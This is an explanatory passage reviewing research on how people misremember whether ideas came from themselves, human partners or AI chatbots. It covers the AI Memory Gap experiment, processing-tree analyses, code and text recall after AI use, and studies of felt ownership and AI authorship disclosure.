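Giving ideas away looks more common than taking them in the middle row, but slightly less common in the bottom row. Hollins and colleagues found no reliable difference on the bottom row's measure, and conclude that unconscious plagiarism is one result of a general difficulty in recalling what came from a particular source. The bottom row is the most useful for oversight because it shows what share of a partner's ideas people took for their own, which can be large even if vanity isn't involved.

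Perfect and colleagues also asked people to recall their partners' ideas. Hollins and colleagues report that people gave away more of their own ideas than they claimed of their partners' when nobody had improved the ideas, but that the pattern reversed for improved ideas. Improvement increased errors only when people recalled their own ideas, so Perfect and colleagues attribute the effect to "mistaken idea ownership" rather than "source confusion", by which they mean a general difficulty in telling the sources apart. The effect is still source confusion in the wider sense, but it runs in one direction, towards claiming a partner's ideas. The tendency to give ideas away therefore offers little reassurance about an author who has developed what the AI gave her.

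The number of ideas from each source may matter too. Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1997) tested people who had worked in groups of different sizes. In every experiment, participants credited their own ideas to others more often than they claimed others' ideas, but they claimed more when they had produced a larger share of the group's ideas. People who cannot remember an idea's source may guess the most likely one, which would explain this pattern. A writer who forgot where an idea came from would then be more likely to credit a chatbot that had listed thirty options than one that had added a single suggestion to her own ten.

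### From uses for a brick to a council paper

Participants in these experiments mostly worked with single words or one-line ideas. A policy proposal has reasons, figures and exceptions, so an author has more details that might help her recognize its source, but also more places to add her own work. A use for a brick also has no hidden flaw like the gap in the city's register. The experiments can therefore support the claim that people mistake others' ideas for their own, but they did not measure whether people then check those ideas less strictly.

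Improving someone else's idea may not increase plagiarism for every kind of material. Rainsford (2018), in *Source monitoring in musical tasks*, repeated the procedure with melodies and found no evidence that improving someone else's melody increased plagiarism by itself. Plagiarism increased when participants encountered the melody again, whatever they did with it. Text is closer to the verbal tasks than to music, but seeing a catchy phrase repeatedly might have a similar effect on a writer.

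The social setting was also unusual. The Psychologist quotes researchers who point out that real interactions "rarely involve people taking turns to generate solutions" while expecting a memory test. They add that participants may not have cared much who first named a member of a category. An author with a reputation to protect might be more careful, although the failed cash reward gives reason to doubt that care is enough. She might also want the credit, a motive the students lacked.

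Most of the partners were human, and people's relation to a partner affects their errors. According to *Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism*, earlier research found that people plagiarised more from a partner of the same sex, and more when they recalled ideas alone than when the partner was present. But The Psychologist reports that a partner's presence did not noticeably help when participants had to list their own and their partner's ideas separately. An author could also make two such lists after writing with a chatbot.

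## Experiments on remembering what the AI supplied

Marsh and Bower's "computer partner" could only find words in a puzzle, but a chatbot can supply ideas and finished sentences, which users can paste in or write up in their own words. Zindulka and colleagues tested what people remember of such work about a week later. Their results are the most direct evidence so far that people mistake an AI's ideas for their own.

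### The AI Memory Gap experiment

The 184 participants were adults in the United States and Britain, and three-quarters of them used AI tools several times a week or more. In the first session, each participant worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans or how students could fairly divide the work on a group essay. For each problem, they entered five ideas of one to three keywords each. They had a chatbot for four of the problems and worked alone on the other four.

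Once participants had all 40 ideas, they produced one sentence about each, using the chatbot for every other idea. The idea and the wording could therefore each come from either the participant or the chatbot, which made this a 2×2 design. Each person produced about ten examples of each combination.

In one example, the chatbot supplied the idea "Resilient infrastructure", and the participant wrote a sentence about "top and tough buildings" that can withstand floods and heatwaves. In another, the participant thought of having each student write a paragraph, and the chatbot supplied a polished sentence about combining everyone's efforts into a cohesive essay.

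Whenever participants used the chatbot, they had to copy its text into the answer box, and they could change it only by deleting parts. When they worked alone, they had to type, because the software blocked pasting. These rules gave the researchers a record of how each idea and sentence had reached the page.

About six days later, participants read 60 sentences, each shown with the problem it addressed. Forty came from their first session and 20 were new. The original keywords did not appear. For each sentence, participants first said whether they remembered working on the solution, which tested item memory. If they said yes, they answered two questions about its source: whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support, and whether they had written the sentence on their own or with AI support. They also rated their confidence in both answers from 0 to 100.

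The memory test was a surprise. When the researchers asked participants at the start of the second session what it would be about, only 18 guessed that it involved remembering their earlier ideas, so few participants are likely to have kept notes.

### What people remembered a week later

Item memory was good. Participants recognised 86.9 per cent of the sentences they had worked on, although they also claimed to remember about a quarter of the new ones. They were less likely to recognise a sentence if they had used the chatbot, especially if it had supplied the wording.

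Source memory depended on how participants had divided the work with the chatbot. This table gives the researchers' estimates of how often a typical participant identified each source correctly.

| How participants had worked | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the wording's source |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own wording | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI idea, own wording | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own idea, AI wording | 64.0% | 80.0% |
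| AI idea, AI wording | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Participants did worst on ideas that the chatbot supplied and they wrote up themselves. They correctly attributed only 37.7 per cent of these ideas to the chatbot and claimed the rest as their own. Simple forgetting cannot explain this result, because guessing between the two possible answers would have been right half the time. Something must have biased them towards the wrong answer, most likely their memory of writing the sentence.

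The paper also describes this result as a 95 per cent drop in the odds of a correct answer, which can be mistaken for a drop in accuracy. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They were about 12 to 1 when participants had done everything themselves (92.4 to 7.6) and about 0.6 to 1 when they had put the AI's ideas into their own words (37.7 to 62.3). Accuracy fell by about 55 percentage points.

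The analyst who took the rising tax from a chatbot and wrote it up herself used the same mixed workflow, so 62 per cent is the best available estimate of *m*, the chance that she mistakes the tax for her own idea when she checks the paper. With the invented value of 0.4, source confusion led to eight more missed errors in every hundred. With 0.62 and the same invented chances of catching an error, it would lead to about twelve more. The experiment gives no better values for those chances.

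Participants remembered the source of the chatbot's ideas much better when the chatbot had also written the sentences. This fits the prediction that rewriting an AI's idea causes the most confusion, and the finding that people more often claim a human partner's ideas as their own after improving them.

Participants also made the opposite mistake, crediting the AI with about 36 per cent of the ideas they had come up with themselves but expressed in the chatbot's wording.

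The rate for AI ideas in people's own wording is about seven times the 8.8 per cent that Stark and Perfect found for improved ideas from human partners. This difference does not show how much more confusing an AI partner is than a human one, because Zindulka and colleagues had no group with a human partner and used different tasks and materials. A direct comparison would have to give people the same ideas in the same way and vary only whether the ideas seemed to come from an AI or a person.

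### How sure people were of the source

Participants were almost as confident when they misidentified an idea's source as when they identified it correctly. Their average confidence in the source was 80.0 out of 100 for AI ideas they had put in their own words and 85.2 for ideas they had both thought of and written up themselves, although accuracy differed between these two workflows by about 55 points.

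Average confidence matters less to a writer than whether she is less sure about the ideas whose source she misremembers. If she always were, she could look up the doubtful ones in the chat log and trust her memory for the rest. This table shows how much more confident participants were about an idea's source when they were right than when they were wrong.

| How participants had worked | Extra confidence when right |
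|---|---|
| Own idea, own wording | 10.6 points |
| AI idea, AI wording | 5.0 points |
| Own idea, AI wording | 1.7 points |
| AI idea, own wording | 0.8 points |

The differences for the two mixed workflows are too small to distinguish from zero. Correlations between confidence and accuracy followed much the same pattern. They were about 0.23 for each of the unmixed workflows, zero for participants' own ideas in AI wording, and −0.09 for AI ideas in participants' own wording. An analyst who opened the log only when she felt unsure would do little better than one who picked ideas to check at random.

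Participants' confidence was a better guide to who had written a sentence than to who had come up with the idea. In every workflow, they were between 5.5 and 11 points more confident when they were right about who wrote the wording than when they were wrong. An author may therefore have a fair sense of which paragraphs she wrote without having a useful sense of which ideas in them are hers. In a University of Bayreuth announcement of the results, Zindulka says it is unrealistic to expect students to report the details of their AI use from memory.

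At the end, participants estimated what percentage of the sources they had identified correctly. Their estimates were 12 per cent too high for ideas and 6 per cent too high for wording. Those who scored better on wording tended to give higher estimates, but for ideas the link was too weak to be reliable. These figures for overconfidence are approximate because the researchers' score also counted whether participants had recognised their old sentences and rejected the new ones, while participants estimated only their accuracy on sources.

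### Separating memory from guessing

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of memory because people who have forgotten a source can still guess it. Someone who answered "on my own" every time would be right about all her own ideas and wrong about all the AI's, without remembering anything. *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* explains that the usual scores mix source memory with guessing and that a *multinomial processing tree* can separate them.

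A processing tree treats each answer as the end of a path with several forks. At each fork the person either succeeds or fails at some mental step, and the model gives each outcome a probability. Researchers then look for the probabilities that best reproduce the answers people actually gave. Zindulka and colleagues used a tree with three forks for a sentence from the first session:

- *d* is the chance that the person recognises the item.
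- *s* is the chance that she remembers its source, if she recognises it. (This is a different quantity from the *s* in the earlier sum about catching errors.)
- *β* is the chance that she guesses "AI", if she does not remember the source.

Suppose the AI supplied an item and the participant says it was hers. In this model there is only one way to reach that answer. She recognised the item, failed to remember its source and guessed that it was her own. The chance of all three is the product of their probabilities:

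P(AI item called own) = *d* (1 − *s*) (1 − *β*)

She can give away an item of her own by the same path, except that she guesses "AI" at the end:

P(own item called AI) = *d* (1 − *s*) *β*

For ideas, the researchers estimated *d* at 0.86, *s* at 0.39 and *β* at 0.43. The chance that a participant claimed an AI idea is then 0.86 × 0.61 × 0.57, or about 0.30. The chance that she credited the AI with her own idea is 0.86 × 0.61 × 0.43, or about 0.23. The next table compares these results with those for wording.

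| | *d* | *s* | *β* | AI item called own | Own item called AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

People recognised their old material equally well in both cases, but they remembered who wrote a sentence much more often than who had the idea. When they couldn't remember, they tended to attribute ideas to themselves and wording to the AI.

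Zindulka and colleagues explain the difference with the source monitoring framework. An idea has little sensory detail, so a half-forgotten one resembles something the person thought of, and working on it may strengthen that impression. A fluent sentence looks like something a chatbot would write. Participants in this study tended to credit themselves with half-forgotten ideas, whereas people who recall a session with a human partner often assume such ideas were the partner's. The study's participants had also produced a sentence for every idea, so they could not rely much on the reasoning "I would remember if it were mine".

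The 0.30 figure is an average over two workflows with very different results, so it is too low for someone like the analyst. It also includes the chance that a participant did not recognise the sentence and so never reached the question about its source, whereas an author rereading a paper with her name on it knows that she worked on it. If *d* is 1 and nothing else changes, the chance of claiming an AI idea as one's own rises to 0.35, and the chance of attributing one's own idea to the AI rises to 0.26.

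### Whether people remembered the idea or inferred it from the wording

Participants saw only the finished sentence at the test, not the keywords, so they may have worked out the idea's source from the wording. A participant who remembered writing a sentence could conclude that the idea was also hers. When the researchers asked about strategies, 58 per cent of participants mentioned style, including tone, grammar, length and whether the spelling was British or American. One instead assumed that the ideas about ocean plastic were mostly hers because she knew the subject well.

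The published figures allow a rough test of how much this inference explains. If a participant remembered nothing about where ideas came from and always credited them to whoever she thought had written the sentence, she would be right about the idea in a mixed workflow only when she was wrong about the sentence. She would be right about 21 per cent of AI ideas in her own wording and 20 per cent of her own ideas in AI wording.

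Real participants identified the source correctly for 37.7 and 64.0 per cent of the ideas, so they were not simply following that rule. The rule also predicts nearly equal numbers of errors in the two mixed workflows, but participants claimed 62 per cent of the AI's ideas as their own in one and attributed 36 per cent of their own ideas to the AI in the other. The imbalance was similar in the unmixed workflows, where participants claimed about 21 per cent of the ideas when the AI had supplied everything and attributed about 8 per cent to the AI when they had done everything themselves. The tendency to claim the AI's ideas therefore appears in the raw errors as well as in the tree model.

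Participants still seem to have relied heavily on wording to infer the source of an idea, which the tree model leaves out. If they had remembered none of the sources of the AI's ideas and guessed "AI" 43 per cent of the time, they would have been right about 43 per cent of those ideas. They did worse than that on AI ideas in their own wording. The most likely reason is that they guessed "AI" less often when the wording was their own.

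Zindulka and colleagues found a related problem when they checked the model. They first tried to fit one tree to both answers, but it could not reproduce how strongly a person's answers about the idea and the wording of the same item were related. They then fitted two separate trees, which matched the average number of each kind of answer well but failed a check on how answers varied together. The researchers therefore treat the estimates as summaries of average behaviour. A more complex tree can test whether people retrieve two features of a source together. *The importance of truth* uses one to study memory of whether information was true and whether it was important. A similar tree for ideas and wording might show whether remembering one helps people remember the other.

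The choice of tree can change a study's conclusions. In *Assumptions behind scoring source and item memory impact on conclusions about memory*, Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017) compared ordinary accuracy scores and several trees on data from younger adults, older adults and people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Whether a group seemed to have trouble remembering items, sources or both depended on the analysis.

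One such choice is that the tree has no path for a lucky guess about an old sentence, which affects what it means to forget a source in the AI experiment. According to the model, participants said they remembered 29 per cent of the new sentences, so some of their yeses to old sentences were presumably guesses too. If people are as good at recognising old sentences as at rejecting new ones, they truly recognised about 57 per cent of their own (0.86 − 0.29), not 86 per cent. The predicted error rates would stay the same, but in many of these errors people would have forgotten the whole sentence, not only its source.

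The evidence that people lean towards crediting the AI with wording is weaker than the evidence that they lean towards crediting themselves with ideas. Averaged over workflows, participants attributed about 15 per cent of their own sentences to the AI and about 15 per cent of the AI's sentences to themselves, so the accuracy figures show no lean either way. The tree model may show one because it also uses *β* for new sentences that people wrongly thought they had worked on. Neither the participant nor the chatbot had produced these sentences in the first session. Some contained invented product names, such as "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp", and a few participants said they took brand names or highly technical terms as signs of AI. The new sentences could therefore account for part of the apparent lean towards the AI.

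A further experiment could test whether people do better when the test also shows the keywords. But the existing test is close to what happens when an author rereads her work. The analyst sees two pages of her own sentences, but not the line in the chat that prompted them. If she infers from those sentences that the tax was her idea, she is just as wrong as if she had misremembered whose idea it was.

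### How far the numbers carry over to real work

The rule about pasting made the experiment more controlled but unlike most writing. Copying a keyword out of a chat window is a distinct action that people might remember. A writer who reads a suggestion, thinks about it and types her own version never performs that action, so she may be worse than these participants at remembering which ideas were the chatbot's. But pasting takes little thought, and people who had to retype the chatbot's ideas might have remembered them better. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

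A "with AI support" answer also covered ideas that did not originate with the chatbot. Some participants could have typed in an idea of their own and pasted back the chatbot's version. If they later said the idea was theirs, the researchers would have counted an error, even though the claim had some merit. The researchers use the label "withAI" because they consider these ideas joint products. The 62 per cent may therefore include some people who remembered correctly but disagreed with the scoring. Future researchers could avoid this by using the chat logs to record whether the participant or the chatbot mentioned each idea first.

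Participants produced 40 short ideas in about 75 minutes, switching between the chatbot and their own work throughout. A week later they had to tell apart many similar items from that one sitting. An author who consults a chatbot once about a paper she cares about has fewer items to confuse, and probably more reason to remember the exchange. Someone who uses a chatbot all day for routine documents is closer to the participants' situation.

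The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, and had no information about the user beyond the chat. A newer assistant that draws on a writer's earlier documents may make suggestions closer to her own thinking, which should make them harder to distinguish from her own ideas. More original suggestions could be easier to distinguish because they are memorable. The researchers tested only one delay, so their results do not show how much people confuse sources after an afternoon or a year.

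Participants also had no access to their chats during the test, because the aim was to measure unaided memory. The error rates therefore apply to people who do not look anything up. There does not yet appear to be a published replication with another model, delay or kind of task.

### Remembering that something came from an AI

People also encounter AI-written text as readers. *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they notice and remember that a website's content is AI-written. The researchers asked 101 German speakers to imagine researching facts for a pub quiz. Participants first read descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content, such as chatbots, and three with human-written content, such as online encyclopedias. They then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the websites. In a surprise test, they saw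 the same statements mixed with 42 new ones and had to say which website each came from or that it was new.

Wrong answers in this kind of test can show whether people remember that a source was an AI. Someone who read on ChatGPT that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts may forget the website but remember that it was an AI. She may then answer "Gemini" but will not answer "Wikipedia". People who remember whether sources are human or AI should confuse AI websites with each other more often than with human ones. Metzger and colleagues used a processing tree model to separate this kind of memory from guessing.

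Participants recognised the statements well, with an estimated probability of 0.79, but they rarely remembered whether the source was an AI or a human. The estimate for source memory was 0.00 for AI-written websites and 0.12 for human-written ones, and only the second differed reliably from zero.

Participants also barely remembered which particular website a statement came from, with estimates of 0.01 for AI websites and 0.05 for human ones. By these figures, someone who recognised a statement from an AI website would name the right website about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for choosing at random among six. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have ignored the sources, so the result is weak evidence that people do not care whether an AI or a person wrote what they read. It would be much stronger evidence about AI if participants had remembered the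 websites well and still mixed up AI and human ones. The researchers plan a follow-up in the United States that makes the sources more prominent.

Readers may also fail to remember labels that identify text as AI-generated. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* reports an experiment in which 58.5 per cent of readers who were shown a text labelled as AI-generated later answered that no source had been given. Only about 35 per cent of the group correctly identified the source as AI. Some of the others may never have noticed the label, rather than forgotten it.

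Participants in these two studies didn't write anything, so "I thought of it" was never a possible answer. The studies are therefore evidence about whether readers keep track of AI as a source, but not about whether writers mistake an AI's ideas for their own. They do make one explanation of the co-writing results more plausible. If people rarely store the fact that something came from an AI, a writer who later tries to recall the source of an idea may remember working on it but have little memory that the AI supplied it.

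### Code and suggestions that appear while typing

Many people use AI without a separate chat. Programmers accept blocks of AI-generated code in their editor, and writers accept suggested phrases that appear at the cursor. No published experiment seems to have measured source memory in either case, but several studies have measured how well people remember the resulting code or text.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave computer science students three short programming problems and analysed results from 55 of them. One group could use ChatGPT and the other could use Google with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89 per cent to the other group's 69, but did worse on a quiz about the tasks and their own solutions. For one quiz question, students had to recall a line of the code they had submitted.

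| Recall of a line of one's own code | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Accurate, 48 hours later | 45% | 65% |
| No line recalled, 48 hours later | 41% | 4% |

The researchers did not test these differences statistically, though the gap in overall quiz scores was reliable at both times. That gap was about the same size right after the task and two days later, so the ChatGPT group did not forget faster. They seem to have learned less about their code in the first place. They also spent less time on it, averaging about 16 minutes compared with 24.

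Prose shows a similar pattern. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words, each with a different interface. After an interview and 50 arithmetic problems, participants tried to reproduce what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average recall was 0.88 for the paragraph they wrote unaided, about 0.78 for the one they wrote with a chatbot that only asked them questions, and 0.38 for the one they wrote with ChatGPT. When asked to pick their own sentence from four options, they chose correctly 63 per cent of the time after using ChatGPT, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) also describes a small preprint study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in which people who had written essays with a language model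 were less able to quote from them straight afterwards.

These studies measured item memory, and weak item memory could either reduce or increase source confusion. A programmer who opens a file and finds code she doesn't remember may rightly suspect that the AI wrote it, following the "it had to be you" rule from experiments with human partners. But if she knows that the file is hers and remembers solving the problem, she may assume that she wrote the code and forgot the details. That inference seems to have misled people in the AI Memory Gap experiment.

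In interviews for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), programmers described difficulty telling AI-generated code from code they had written themselves. One was annoyed when new AI code was mixed in with changes he had not yet saved to the project's history, because the two were hard to separate later. Another wanted a tool to mark the handwritten sections. These complaints show that code often gives no sign of its origin, but they don't show how often programmers guess wrong. Zindulka and colleagues also cite research that found frequent misattribution of code copied from the website Stack Overflow. That research examined declared authorship, meaning how projects credited the code, and does not show what the programmers remembered.

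The best evidence on suggestions that appear while a person types concerns how AI ideas get into text that people write themselves. Bhat and colleagues analysed logs from 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media, 462 of them without AI. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, had about four times the odds of writing about that topic. Some of this increase came from participants accepting the suggested text, but the odds were still 1.65 times as high when the researchers counted only the words participants had typed themselves.

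Those typed passages are AI ideas in the writer's own wording, the combination that people in the AI Memory Gap experiment remembered worst. The link does not prove that each suggestion gave the writer the idea. The model based its suggestions on what she had already written, so it might have suggested a topic she was going to write about anyway. One interviewee found the first suggestions close to what they already planned to write.

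Some writers may also remember a suggestion too poorly to judge its source later. One participant read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant, and then began accepting them without reading to the end. If she returned to her essay after a week, she might find sentences she had never properly read, even though she remembered writing the essay.

The logging software in Bhat and colleagues' study would make a direct test fairly easy. It records every suggestion and edit, so researchers could invite writers back after a week, show them points from their essays and ask which ones the AI had raised first. Scoring the answers would be harder. When a suggestion appears two seconds into a pause and matches what the writer was about to say, researchers can't tell from the log who thought of it first, only that the AI wrote it first.

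## Feeling that an AI-assisted text is one's own

People who have just written with AI usually report less ownership of the text than people who wrote alone, and many credit the AI with part of the work. These findings seem to count against self-misattribution, in which writers take an AI's ideas for their own. Writers who often did this might be expected to feel that the finished text was theirs, and the people in these studies clearly haven't forgotten the AI.

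### Ownership straight after writing

Gero, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Planning to Revision*, had 253 people outline, draft and revise a short argumentative essay. One group worked without AI, and each of the others had AI help at a single stage. In the drafting group, the AI wrote the whole essay from the participant's outline. Participants then rated the statement "I feel this piece of writing is truly mine" and estimated how much of the essay's ideas and text to credit to the AI. The table shows the results. The percentages for planning and revision are ranges that cover both groups.

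| AI help | Felt ownership | Ideas credited to AI | Text credited to AI | Essay quality (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Highest | 2–4% | 2–4% | 5.69 |
| Planning | Slightly lower | 11–16% | 10–24% | 5.85 |
| Revision | Lower | 11–16% | 10–24% | 5.79 |
| Drafting | Lowest (a fall of 1.65 points) | 27% | 57% | 7.27 |

The drafting group produced the best essays but felt the least ownership of them. "The ideas were mine, but what resulted was not," one participant said. Help with planning hardly reduced this feeling of ownership, perhaps partly because many participants ignored the AI's suggestions or found them redundant.

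The drafting group credited the AI with 27 per cent of the ideas, even though they had written the outlines themselves. The AI may have added points when it expanded the outlines. Participants may also have credited it with some of their own ideas because these came back in the AI's words. Zindulka and colleagues found that people made this mistake a week after writing. The 27 per cent is the participants' own estimate, so we cannot tell from it how much each explanation contributed.

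The thesis *Understanding How Students use ChatGPT in Writing and How Instructors Perceive it* describes a similar pattern among 77 college students who could use ChatGPT however they liked. Those who had it generate a full essay felt less ownership, while those who used it only for planning or reviewing felt about as much ownership as students who did not use it.

The programming students in Bergh and Vassar's experiment also felt less ownership when they had used AI. Right after the task, those with ChatGPT considered 45 per cent of their submitted code their own, compared with 81 per cent for those who could only search the web. On a five-point scale of felt ownership, the ChatGPT group averaged 2.9 and the web-search group 4.3. Only 2 of the 29 students with ChatGPT would have claimed sole authorship, compared with half of the web-search group.

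The 45 per cent is an average across students who worked in very different ways. Fifteen of the students with ChatGPT pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted its solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Answers ranged widely, as one would expect if students were describing what they had actually done. The question of what percentage of the code is one's own is also more about where the code came from than about a feeling. The researchers did not compare the answers with each student's actual share of the code, so it is unclear how accurate the answers were.

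### Signing a text that feels like the AI's

The distinction between felt ownership and declared authorship in research on AI writing comes largely from *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023). In its first experiment, 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI-written one, chose another from three AI-written versions, and received the last with no say in its content. They then posted all four on a website and filled in the author's name.

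When asked "To whom should this text belong?", participants mostly placed the AI-written postcards towards the AI's end of the scale. Letting them edit or choose a postcard made no reliable difference to these ratings. But for each kind of AI-written postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author, alone or alongside themselves. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the *AI ghostwriter effect*.

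Participants knew that the postcards came from the AI, so the effect is not a memory error. They had only just received the postcards, and their answers about who should own them show that they remembered the source. They also gave reasons for not crediting the AI. One called it "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say", and another expected that recipients "would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered". Others pointed out that human ghostwriters often go uncredited too. Seventeen of the 30 thought that people should not have to label AI-assisted texts.

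A second experiment makes forgetting an even less likely explanation. Draxler and colleagues gave 96 people finished postcards and had them choose the authors from a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3", the model that had written the texts. This time 71 of them named the AI. The menu probably reminded people that they could credit an AI, or made it seem normal to do so, but it is unlikely to have restored a memory lost within minutes. People's sense of ownership correlated only weakly (0.24) with whether they named the AI.

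The second experiment also compared an AI with a supposed human partner. Each participant received two postcards written by GPT-3, one presented as the work of an AI and the other as the work of a person called Sasha. Participants claimed slightly more ownership when they thought the writer was an AI. The difference was small, but it suggests that people may find it easier to regard a text as theirs when no other person has a claim to it. This result doesn't show whether they would also be more likely to forget an AI's contribution than Sasha's.

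Social norms also affect disclosure. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task they had done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. Some would disclose the AI's part because otherwise, as one put it, "I'd be taking way more credit than I deserve". Another was not ashamed of the work but would be careful about mentioning AI because of the stigma.

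A missing credit is therefore poor evidence that an author has forgotten the AI, and a better memory would not necessarily correct it.

### What restores the feeling

People feel more ownership of AI-written text when they put more into it. In an earlier study, Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel had people write prompts of between 3 and 150 words for AI-generated short stories. The longer the prompt, the more people felt that the story was theirs. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2026), they tried to encourage longer prompts without requiring them. To submit fewer than 150 words, people had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times, and shorter prompts required more holding or sliding.

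The 29 participants wrote longer prompts with either device than with an ordinary button, and they felt more ownership of the stories. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain part of the difference. In a second experiment with 30 people, an AI also suggested ways to expand the prompts. These suggestions made the prompts longer still but did not increase ownership. Longer prompts alone therefore do not seem to increase ownership, and people probably need to do some of the thinking themselves to feel that a story is theirs.

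The stronger feeling of ownership in these experiments may have been justified, because a person who specifies the characters and the ending contributes more to the story than one who types three words. Felt ownership can therefore rise without any confusion about who contributed what.

In a survey by Wei and colleagues, people felt ownership when they led the work, went back and forth with the AI or rewrote its output, and lost it when they only approved what the AI produced. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one respondent said. The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users recruited through professional networks, social media and university channels, so it is better evidence of what can affect ownership than of how often it does. Students interviewed for *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* likewise kept a sense of ownership when they set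 the goals, evaluated the AI's output and revised it in their own voice.

People can even feel strong ownership of something they could not have made alone. In Wei and colleagues' survey, 42 per cent of respondents said of a task that felt like theirs that they could definitely have done it without AI, compared with 63 per cent for a task that did not feel like theirs. Some had long wanted to publish illustrated stories but could not draw, so they used AI to produce the pictures they had imagined. They knew the AI had made the illustrations, but the project felt like theirs because the vision was their own.

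Understanding the work also affected whether people felt it was their own. One respondent said of a codebase they did not understand, "I don't even feel responsible for it". Someone who feels this way has probably not forgotten that an AI wrote the code.

Whether people write before or after using AI may also affect how much ownership they feel. In an experiment described by Penn State, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave about 270 professionals writing tasks like those in their jobs. According to *Write the bad first draft yourself*, an online lesson that summarises the results, people who wrote a draft and then refined it with AI felt as much ownership as people who used no AI. Those who copied and pasted the AI's text felt much less.

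*PeerPen* (2026) studied an AI tool for people who offer mental health support online. One participant felt that they and the AI split the work about evenly, but felt surest that a response was their own when they wrote it before asking the AI to strengthen it. Two others felt that they were only cleaning up the AI's text, and one of them would have preferred to write first.

An AI can also help without supplying sentences. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, 401 people wrote about things they were grateful for. The AI asked some of them reflective questions and offered the others words to continue their sentences. Those who got questions felt more ownership of their text than those who got suggested wording. Within the second group, people who accepted more of the wording felt less ownership.

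### Why editing and rewriting complicate the picture

Editing an AI's draft does not necessarily make it feel like one's own. *Write the bad first draft yourself* suggests a likely reason, based on Gero and colleagues' experiment. Participants in the drafting group edited the AI's text more heavily than other people revised their own prose, yet about nine in ten of the AI's five-word sequences survived. In *Ai.llude* (2024), a study of creative writing, people tended to feel less ownership of stories that contained more AI text, but the relationship was weak and the effect of rewriting was unclear.

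In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, and wrote others unaided. They judged the edited texts to be as true to their own style as those they wrote unaided. A software measure of style showed that editing had moved the drafts towards each person's own writing, but the edited texts were still closer to the AI's writing than to the person's.

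These participants knew that an AI had written the drafts, so they misjudged the style rather than forgetting the source. But if someone thinks an edited draft sounds just like her and a month later has forgotten who wrote it, its style will do little to help her work that out.

People tend to feel more ownership of an AI's text or idea when they put more of their own work into it. In the memory experiments, similar work on other people's ideas led participants to wrongly claim some of those ideas as their own. One of Wei and colleagues' respondents said that even a poor AI output can be useful, because disagreeing with it "becomes part of my own thinking". Such work is a good reason to feel ownership of the result, but it could also make it harder to remember which parts came from the AI.

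Working on a text may produce both the feeling of ownership and the false claims, without the feeling causing the claims. In Perfect and Stark's experiments, students wrongly claimed as their own hardly more of the ideas they had improved for themselves than of those they had improved for an older adult, so a sense of personal connection does not seem to have caused the errors. This is only indirect evidence about felt ownership, but it is a reason not to treat the feeling as an early stage of the memory error.

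### How low ownership and false claims can both occur

The ownership studies and the memory experiments seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. Gero and colleagues asked about "this piece of writing", and Draxler and colleagues asked about a whole postcard, while Zindulka and colleagues asked about each idea separately from its wording. A person can correctly say that a text is mostly the AI's and still be wrong about where its third argument came from.

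The largest effects on ownership and on source memory also occur in different workflows. People's sense of ownership falls most when the AI writes the text. They were worst at remembering an idea's source when the AI had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence themselves, with 37.7 per cent correct. The closest match to this workflow in Gero and colleagues' experiment is the planning group, whose sense of ownership hardly fell.

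The analyst also worked this way, so she might have felt that the paper was hers on the day she finished it, even with the chat still fresh in her mind. People who receive finished essays or postcards feel little ownership of them, but this is weak evidence that she would remember where the tax came from. The comparison is limited because it combines different people and tasks, and because Gero and colleagues' planning group may not have used many of the AI's ideas.

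Researchers also measure ownership at different times, though usually within minutes after people finish writing, when they can still remember what the AI did. Writers may start out knowing how much the AI contributed and come to feel more ownership as they forget. This conjecture fits what psychologists know about source memory, but the ownership studies do not show the feeling growing over time.

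Low ownership at the time of writing could instead protect a writer from later mistaking the AI's text for her own. If she thinks "this isn't really mine" as she accepts a suggestion, she may remember that reaction, and it could help her identify the source. The ways of working that restore ownership might then remove some of this protection. But they might also make the source easier to recall by giving writers more memories of the exchange, such as an argument with the chatbot over a bad answer.

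A few studies come close to testing these possibilities. Two days after their first experiment, Draxler and colleagues asked the same 30 people how each postcard had been made. They treated this as a side question and published the results only in an online supplement. Because they asked about whole postcards, they tested memory of how each text was produced, not of who supplied each idea. Bergh and Vassar tested what students remembered of their code after 48 hours but measured ownership only in the first session.

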